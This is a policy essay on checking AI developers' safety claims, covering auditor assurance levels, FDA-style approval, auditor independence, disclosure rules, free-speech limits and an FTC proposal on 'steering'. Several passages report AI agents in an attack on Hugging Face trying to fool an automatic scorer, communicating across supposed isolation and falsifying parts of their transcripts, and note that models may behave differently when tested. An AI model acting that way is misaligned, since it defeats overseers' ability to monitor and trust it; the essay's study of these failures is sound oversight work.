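The National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's own forum, hears complaints from competitors. A rival AI developer would be well informed and would investigate at its own expense. When OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra kept changing the mathematics score of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic was well placed to say which figure was right. Reviewers at a forum could have asked OpenAI for the records of each run without showing them to Anthropic.

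Rivals know much less about each other's safety work. The nearest precedent for checking it is from 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested the safety of each other's models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists the exchange among several promising developments. Such a test can show how a rival's model behaves, but not whether the rival ran the tests described in its own system card. Each company also had to agree to give the other access. A company that accuses a competitor of careless testing can also expect questions about its own testing.

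### Independent auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose that outsiders verify a developer's safety and security claims, and compare its practices with relevant standards, using secure access to information the company doesn't publish. They argue that publication alone would not be enough because some details should stay secret and others mean little to non-experts. Accountants already do something similar when they examine a company's private books and publish an opinion on them. Several of the co-authors work for organizations that assess AI developers, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have a professional interest in the idea.

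The paper's *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) indicate how much confidence readers can place in an audit. At the lower levels, the auditor accepts more of what the company says without checking it.

| Level | Time | Access | What auditors could catch | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Use of several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off, plus a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
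| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's inner workings, samples of test logs, records of decisions and incidents, and staff interviews | Carelessness, cherry-picked results and broken policies in the areas they sample | Problems elsewhere, hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years | Everything inside all the models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
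| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, checks on the computer hardware and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues estimate that AAL-1 costs $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 costs $1 million or more, and higher levels cost several million dollars a year, but they stress that these are loose guesses. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

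The right level depends on the claim. At AAL-1, auditors could support a statement such as "in three weeks of testing we found no evidence that this system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack". They could not confirm that a company had run the tests in its system card, because at that level they mostly take the company's word. At AAL-2, they would repeat a sample of the company's tests to see whether it had run them as described. California alleges that OpenAI's monitoring and test environments did not match its public assurances. Finding that kind of gap between policy and practice would also take AAL-2. Showing that a company had deliberately hidden something would generally take AAL-3.

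An AAL-2 audit costs at least $1 million, the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53, so the threat of one fine is unlikely to persuade a company to pay for an audit. Brundage and colleagues hope that insurers and government buyers will ask for audits.

They also want auditors to look at the whole company instead of one model, because a correct finding about one model can mislead if the company uses riskier models internally or changes its settings after the auditors leave. For example, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through a store of software packages that their test environments shared. An auditor who examined only OpenAI's public products would have had no reason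 to look there.

### An "FDA for AI"

Javorsky's 2024 essay in Noema magazine, *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, compares AI developers to Clark Stanley, who sold a snake oil liniment at shows in the American West. In 1916 government chemists found that the liniment was mostly mineral oil, and he was fined $20. Javorsky is a physician and scientist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks. She thinks AI companies' promises to cure cancer and end poverty are similarly short of specifics.

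Her main argument is that if testing is voluntary, a company that pays for it falls behind competitors that don't, so every company has a reason to skimp. A rule that binds all of them removes the disadvantage. She would make developers prove that a system is safe before release, give an agency the power to audit them, and require them to report harm afterwards.

The AI Now Institute is more cautious but sees similar advantages. The FDA's power is greatest just before a drug goes on sale, when the maker needs its permission to sell, and drops sharply afterwards. FDA staff and the maker also agree on a trial's *end points*, the outcomes that will show whether the drug works. AI Now contrasts this with *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. The AI company usually chooses its own methods and measures, and the results don't show whether the product works.

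Benamouzig and Carpenter explain that drug regulators examine both benefits and dangers because both are unknown for a new drug. Trials measure them so that the regulator can weigh one against the other. AI Now argues that AI policy has concentrated on danger and neglected evidence of benefit, so nobody can weigh the two properly.

AI Now also raises the best objection to copying the FDA. A regulator can't judge whether a general-purpose model is safe and effective without knowing what people will use it for, and developers seldom make specific claims about such models that a regulator could test. The FDA regulates suppliers of drug ingredients, but it is strictest about the finished drug and its stated use. An AI version of the FDA would therefore be better suited to a tool that summarizes hospital records than to the general model underneath it. For the general model, AI Now suggests requiring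 documentation and drawing on financial regulation or emissions monitoring.

Critics of the FDA point to the cost of approval. Javorsky herself reports that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell about eightyfold between 1950 and 2010. She blames part of this fall on officials' fear of approving a bad drug. An eightyfold fall is more than six halvings, and Grabowski and colleagues estimated that the 1962 law made each new drug 2.3 times as expensive, which accounts for little more than one of them. Later FDA requirements may explain some of the rest.

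Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments could hire and retain enough experts to do most of the checking, or keep up with new models. They prefer private auditors under public supervision, partly because this avoids giving one institution too much power over AI. Governments can still do some of the checking. By their account, the British and American AI institutes tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. But an agency that had to approve every important release would need many more staff than an institute that chooses what to test.

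### How far does an AI model resemble a medicine?

The FDA approves a drug with one formula for stated uses, while an AI service changes often under the same name and customers use it for tasks that nobody listed in advance. New models also come out often. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, GPT-6 Astra in September, and at least two other models in between, or about one every ten weeks. The 1938 law gave the FDA sixty days to object to a new drug. A review that long would take up most of the time that a model is its company's newest.

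The state could instead approve particular uses, such as summarizing hospital records with no more than a stated rate of serious errors. This would be closer to drug approval, but AI would still lack the safeguards that surround drugs. AI Now points out that doctors must act in their patients' interest and provide a second line of defense when the FDA's review is not rigorous enough, while AI has no similar professional obligations. The people affected by an AI system often aren't its customers. An employer may buy a system that screens job applicants, who can neither choose another system nor see its error rate.

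Patent medicines also differed from AI models in that most of them didn't work. If the government had taken Peruna off the market, its buyers would have lost an alcoholic drink and perhaps some comfort. AI models can write working programs and solve hard problems, so refusing or delaying a good one would deprive its users of real benefits. An approval agency would also spend much of its effort checking whether models work at all, which is already settled for the leading ones. Buyers need more help finding out how often a model fails, and everyone else needs to know whether it could cause a disaster.

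Requiring approval before release is easier to defend for dangerous abilities. Patent medicines mostly hurt the people who took them, but a model that helps someone build a biological weapon could kill people who never used it, and fining the developer afterward would not undo that. The evidence would be weaker than for a drug, though, because tests before release provide little information about very rare events, and a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

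A rule that applied only at release would also have missed the best-known recent failure, the attack on Hugging Face, because at least one of the models involved was an unreleased internal OpenAI model. Drug law, as Javorsky notes, requires companies to report serious harm during clinical trials, before a drug goes on sale. An equivalent for AI would go further than SB 53 and require developers to report every serious loss of control during testing, whether or not anyone was hurt.

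A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it from everyone within hours, while the FDA had to trace Elixir Sulfanilamide across the country. For harm that is gradual and reversible, such as wrong answers about billing, checking after release could therefore work better for AI than it did for medicines. Javorsky worries that nobody can recall software the way the FDA recalls a drug, and that is true of a model whose weights anyone can download.

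### Who pays, who grants access and who may publish

Auditors have a reason to please the companies that pay them. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. Other professions treat a client as a threat to a firm's independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 percent of the firm's annual fees. With a 10 percent limit, a firm that did only frontier AI audits would need at least ten clients. Only twelve developers had published frontier safety frameworks when Stelling and colleagues scored them, so the market would have room for one such firm. Brundage and colleagues concede that AI may need a higher limit, or firms with other business. They want progress by the end of 2026 toward a system in which companies do not pay their auditors directly.

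METR, the nonprofit that led the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, takes no payment from the developers it assesses, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyze the evidence. The arrangement was reasonable because it covered computing rather than salaries, but METR still depended on OpenAI for access.

OpenAI chose the dates and the questions. Wijk and colleagues, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They were originally supposed to have two, but OpenAI invited them back twice when they raised questions and reported gaps in the data. It eventually gave them about 1,300 full transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans to fix the problem.

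This access produced facts that nobody could have learned from outside. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hugging Face had thought they were mainly after the test answers. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, making it look as if they had run a different command. An auditor who relies on a developer's logs therefore has to consider that the models may have altered them, even if the company is honest.

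OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from more than a hundred in the private version. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They stood by their findings, but admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but a financial auditor who softened a report to keep a client's goodwill would be in trouble.

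Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI in September whether the investigators had had unrestricted access to the relevant logs for the whole operation. Later that month OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle was that the company should get time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible when a report describes a security hole that others could exploit, but it is harder to justify when the report finds that a company misdescribed its tests, because customers may rely on the false statement in the meantime.

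### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also need the company's staff to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety team members, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact.

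OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct and did not connect the dismissals with METR. It has not said publicly what information the three mishandled.

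The researchers gave different accounts of why they were dismissed. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was over how he had communicated with METR. He replied publicly that "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said OpenAI accused her of getting into an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking concerns about the Astra model to the press and said they feared OpenAI would use the case to end or restrict METR's work.

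According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported two weeks later that OpenAI's security staff had found that some of the researchers used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app the company had not approved. Greenblatt was one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI reportedly said this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

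Both accounts could be partly true. A company has to control who sends its secrets to whom, and self-deleting messages destroy records that investigators might later need. But if the company can dismiss an auditor's main contact without explaining publicly what he did wrong, other employees may decide it is safest to tell auditors very little. OpenAI could reduce this risk by writing down in advance which employees may discuss what with an auditor, and through which channels. Brundage and colleagues recommend written access agreements of this kind, quick independent mediation of disputes and protected channels for whistleblowers.

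On November 16 OpenAI announced a pilot program with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes assessors working on site in a secure environment, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes, conversations with employees and publication. Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the program falls far short of that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but he considered the four organizations good choices and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. Because the program is voluntary, OpenAI can narrow the access later.

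## How could developers get round such rules, and could the rules backfire?

AI developers could get round a rule much as patent medicine sellers did, by moving a claim to a place, speaker or wording the rule does not cover. Some AI developers have already made claims in ways a narrow rule would miss, though outsiders usually can't tell whether they meant to avoid scrutiny.

### Statements outside the system card

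After the 1906 Act, a medicine maker could tone down its label without changing its newspaper advertisements. An AI developer's system card is the closest equivalent to a label. OpenAI later added a caution about GPT-6 Astra's 0 percent rate of unauthorized hacking to the system card, but left the figure unqualified in the launch announcement, which more customers probably read.

Executives' remarks, such as Sam Altman's promise of "employee level" access for OpenAI's outside evaluators, are even further removed from the official documents. SB 53 bans false statements by a developer, but a company could argue that something its chief executive said in an interview or posted on social media was only his own opinion.

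Legislators could close this gap by covering every public statement, in any medium, by the company or by its officers when they talk about its products or tests. They could also require a company to publish a correction wherever it made the original claim. They should limit the rule to statements of fact. If it also covered an executive's guess on a podcast about when AI will cure a disease, executives would stop making such guesses in public, and these are useful to listeners.

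### Official tests and user rankings

"Guaranteed under the Pure Food and Drugs Act" was a true statement that shoppers misread as government approval. A developer could now truthfully say that a government institute tested its model before release, and customers may not know that the British and American institutes test models but do not license them. Customers could misread "complies with SB 53" in the same way, because California does not approve a safety framework before the company publishes it. Private testers can also make a product seem officially approved, as the supposedly independent report on Evolv's weapons scanners did.

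Officials abolished the old guaranty's printed phrase in 1914. Similarly banning mentions of outside tests would be a mistake, because buyers benefit from knowing that outsiders tested a model. A better rule would require a company that mentions an outside test to state the version tested, the date and the testers' conclusion, and to disclose whether it paid the testers or could edit their report. A government institute could put the same conditions in its agreements with developers without waiting for a new law.

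User rankings work like testimonials. Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, so the votes were real but were for a different version from the one released to the public. Under the FTC's endorsement guides, an advertiser already cannot use someone else's praise to make a claim that would be deceptive if the advertiser made it directly. A rule for rankings could also require that the score be for the version customers get, and that the company state how many versions it entered. Even an honest ranking shows only which answers visitors liked, so a company would still need separate evidence that the answers were correct.

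### Words too vague to test

In a proposed policy statement in July 2026, the FTC quoted some developers' slogans, including "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket". *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026), published by the think tank TechFreedom, calls these puffery that ordinary customers don't take seriously. Sayyed may be right, but being seen as puffery also makes such slogans attractive to developers. If DoNotPay had advertised something "like a lawyer in your pocket" instead of a "robot lawyer", it would probably have been safer from the FTC, and many customers would have got much the same impression.

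A regulator can find out what impression a slogan gives by using a *copy test*, in which researchers show an advertisement to a sample of consumers and ask what they took it to mean. The FTC relied on consumer surveys in a case against ECM BioFilms, which sold an additive that supposedly made plastic biodegradable. A federal appeals court accepted the surveys in 2017 as valid evidence of an implied claim. If a sizable minority of people think "an expert in your pocket" means that the chatbot is as accurate as a human expert, the company needs evidence that it is.

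Safety frameworks need a different approach because few consumers read them. The law could require companies to define words such as "severe" and interpret any undefined word against the company, as FTC commissioner Andrew Ferguson did with "bias" in the IntelliVision case. This would not cover opinions. Sayyed points out that under its 1983 policy on deception the FTC generally does not act against subjective claims or correctly stated opinions, so a company could write "we believe our test environments are secure" instead of "our test environments are secure". The evidence rule would still have some effect if readers took the sentence to mean that the company had checked.

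### Delay and new categories

The FTC's case over the word "Liver" in Carter's Little Liver Pills lasted sixteen years, and the pills stayed on sale throughout. A much shorter delay could be enough for an AI developer, because its next model may be out within months and an order that covered claims about only one model could be obsolete before it took effect. Orders should also cover similar claims about later models, much as the nationwide ban on Prevagen's slogans extends to similar claims.

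A company can also argue that its product belongs in a category with lighter rules, as makers of herbal remedies could once Congress created the structure/function claim. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about whether the model belonged in the category that needed extra safeguards under OpenAI's own framework. Whoever is right about that model, a company that defines its categories after testing can choose definitions that suit it. Registering those definitions with an outsider before testing would prevent this.

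### Would developers publish less?

A company can avoid penalties for misdescribing its safety tests by publishing nothing about them. If the law punishes only false statements, lawyers may advise companies to say as little as possible, and the public could end up knowing less than before.

The strength of this effect depends on the penalty. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a court would find a particular statement misleading. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation makes the expected fine $100,000, which is negligible for a company with revenue above $500 million. California's older Unfair Competition Law is a bigger threat because violations add up. With the same odds and a penalty like the $302 million Johnson & Johnson had to pay, the expected cost is about $30 million. Legal fees and bad publicity would add to both figures.

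Companies' disclosures since SB 53 took effect give mixed evidence. OpenAI volunteered some unwelcome results about Astra, and Anthropic published a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, though with key parts blacked out. But OpenAI had not publicly disclosed many of the losses of control it later admitted to California's investigators.

These examples can't show what the companies would have published without the law. A fairer test would be to score their 2026 documents against the checklists that researchers used in 2025 for the White House commitments and the safety frameworks, and compare the totals. Even then, any difference could be partly due to other events in 2026, notably the attack on Hugging Face and the lawsuits.

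Mandatory disclosure is the usual reply to this objection. If a company has to publish a list of its safety tests, with the versions and results, it can't avoid liability by saying nothing. Buyers' suspicion alone is unlikely to be enough. Cereal shoppers in the 1980s could treat a missing fiber figure as a bad sign because they knew cereals contain fiber. Most chatbot users don't know which safety tests to expect, so they won't notice a missing one.

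Disclosure rules may lead companies to publish only what the law lists and drop the extra information they used to volunteer. A company might also hesitate to correct a mistake if the correction could be used against it. SB 53's good-faith exception helps, because a developer can fix an error in its system card with less fear. Lawmakers could go further and reduce penalties for companies that correct mistakes promptly, before anyone complains.

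### How far the First Amendment allows such rules

American governments are in the strongest legal position when they punish a false factual claim about a product. Sayyed notes that the U.S. Supreme Court repeated in *Chiles v. Salazar* (March 2026) that fraud is one of the few traditional categories of speech that the government can restrict based on content without automatically facing the strictest constitutional test. A company that advertises a safety test it never ran is unlikely to succeed with a free-speech defense. Statements that don't look like advertising, such as a research blog post or an executive's opinion, are harder cases.

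Making companies speak is harder. In *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court let the state require "purely factual and uncontroversial information". In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), it refused to extend that rule to a California law that made clinics opposed to abortion tell patients about state-funded abortions. In 2015 the D.C. Circuit struck down a requirement that some manufacturers report that their products had not been found free of minerals that fund armed groups in central Africa, objecting to the government making a company "publicly condemn itself".

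The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal trial courts in California, applied similar reasoning to technology companies in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech and misinformation. The court held that this probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give their opinions on controversial subjects. Developers could cite the case to challenge SB 53. The state could answer that a company describes its own tests and plans in its own words in a safety framework, and that the risk of a biological weapon is a very different subject from hate speech.

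Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three advocacy groups that usually oppose government control of speech, think that some AI disclosure rules could survive. They suggest short, standard model cards, similar to nutrition labels. They also suggest publishing *system prompts*, the hidden instructions that a company gives its model. A system prompt already exists, so publishing it would not make a developer take sides in a debate. The groups cite a 2026 study by Anna Neumann and colleagues in which 89 percent of participants favored some openness about system prompts.

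They would not require benchmark scores yet, because many benchmarks are poor measures of what they are meant to test. They suggest using the scores to support claims a developer has already chosen to make. This approach is close to the FTC's reasonable-basis rule and does not compel new speech.

Requiring a developer to report facts, such as how many times it ran a test, on which version and with what result, is different from requiring it to label its own model "unsafe", which is a judgment it might sincerely dispute. An independent auditor could make that judgment instead, so the developer would not have to say anything it doesn't believe.

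The law is least settled on a model's output. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show and in what order as protected expression. The three groups argue that deciding how to train a model is the same kind of editorial choice. Sayyed is more cautious because the Court did not decide this question, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised AI as an open question in a separate opinion.

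### The FTC's proposal on "steering"

The FTC has proposed a rule of thumb that would depend on the answer. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to explain how federal law applies to state laws that make AI companies alter truthful answers. Colorado's AI law was the main target. According to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, a March deadline passed, Colorado replaced the law, and some observers assumed the agency had dropped the idea. The FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to publish the proposal, which came out on July 1, 2026.

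The FTC argues that AI companies have told customers in their marketing, directly and by implication, that their systems are designed to give the best answer that technology and resources allow. Customers rely on this, and according to a figure the FTC cites, more than 90 percent of the time they accept AI answers without checking them. The FTC therefore argues that a company deceives customers if it secretly trains a model to pursue some other aim. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) quotes the FTC's example of a developer that distorts answers to factual questions to correct what it sees as "historical injustices".

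Honest mistakes such as hallucinations would not by themselves count as violations. Obeying a state law would not excuse a company. A company could avoid liability by disclosing its aims, but only if the disclosure were prominent enough to change what customers expect, so a line in the terms of service would not be enough.

The basic idea is sound. If a company secretly took money to make its assistant recommend one brand of running shoes, a runner who asked for the best shoe for flat feet would be cheated. Sayyed supports several parts of the proposal, including that AI is not exempt from the law, that a company's motives don't matter, and that fine print can't correct a misleading impression.

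Sayyed's main objection is that the FTC has not shown what customers believe. It inferred one industry-wide promise from a few slogans used by different companies. The figure on fact-checking shows that people rely on the answers, but they may well expect a model to balance accuracy against safety, law and good manners. The FTC accepted that AI systems often pursue several aims at once and that customers often expect this. According to Sayyed, its main evidence that any company is secretly distorting facts is a single news report about one employee's remarks, a standard of evidence the FTC would not accept from an advertiser.

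Developers also promise different things, and customers can choose between them on that basis. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out that xAI sold its chatbot Grok as "truth-seeking" and Anthropic sold Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure".

It is also hard to decide what counts as an accurate answer. A regulator could check whether a date or a dosage is right, but not whether advice about a marriage is. Critics add that correcting bias can make a system more accurate. Beaudet, writing for the Digital Chamber, an industry group, gives the example of facial recognition that needs further training before it works equally well on Black and white faces. A company that fixed the kind of fault the FTC alleged in IntelliVision's software should not have to worry that the fix was "steering". In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination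 Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center also rejects the idea that removing bias deceives consumers.

The proposal is also lopsided. The FTC's examples of improper aims, such as "equity", are mostly left-wing, while the agency exempts refusals to help with hacking. Customers may well expect those refusals, but Sayyed objects that the FTC didn't analyze whether they do. The three advocacy groups warn that a future Commission could use the same theory against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines.

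The FTC has declined this kind of job before. In 2004 it refused to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because its chairman thought the First Amendment left it to the public to judge the news, Keith Fentonmiller recalls in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026). Fentonmiller also doubts that disclosure would always work. Truthly, a chatbot with an openly Catholic outlook, advertises that it "tells you the truth", so a customer might not know whether to believe the disclosure or the slogan.

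The FTC's claim that its statement overrides conflicting state laws looks weakest. Sayyed points out that a developer could satisfy both governments by changing its model as Colorado requires and telling customers that it had done so. A policy statement also doesn't bind courts, and BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* adds that this one has even less weight as a draft. The Federal Register, which published the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on July 7, still listed it as proposed at the end of August, a month after comments closed.

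Sayyed's narrower version of the theory would keep most of what is useful. It would cover only what an investigator can verify, such as whether a system followed a constraint the company had announced, used the sources it named, or avoided data the company had promised not to use. The FTC could also apply it to undisclosed payments for recommendations.

The wider version could also harm the FTC's ordinary work on deceptive advertising. In 1978 the agency proposed limits on television advertising of sugary foods to children, and the Washington Post accused it of trying to become a "great national nanny". Congress then cut back its powers. If the FTC took a developer to court over the political slant of a chatbot's answers and lost, other developers would cite the ruling in cases about false accuracy figures and tests that never took place.
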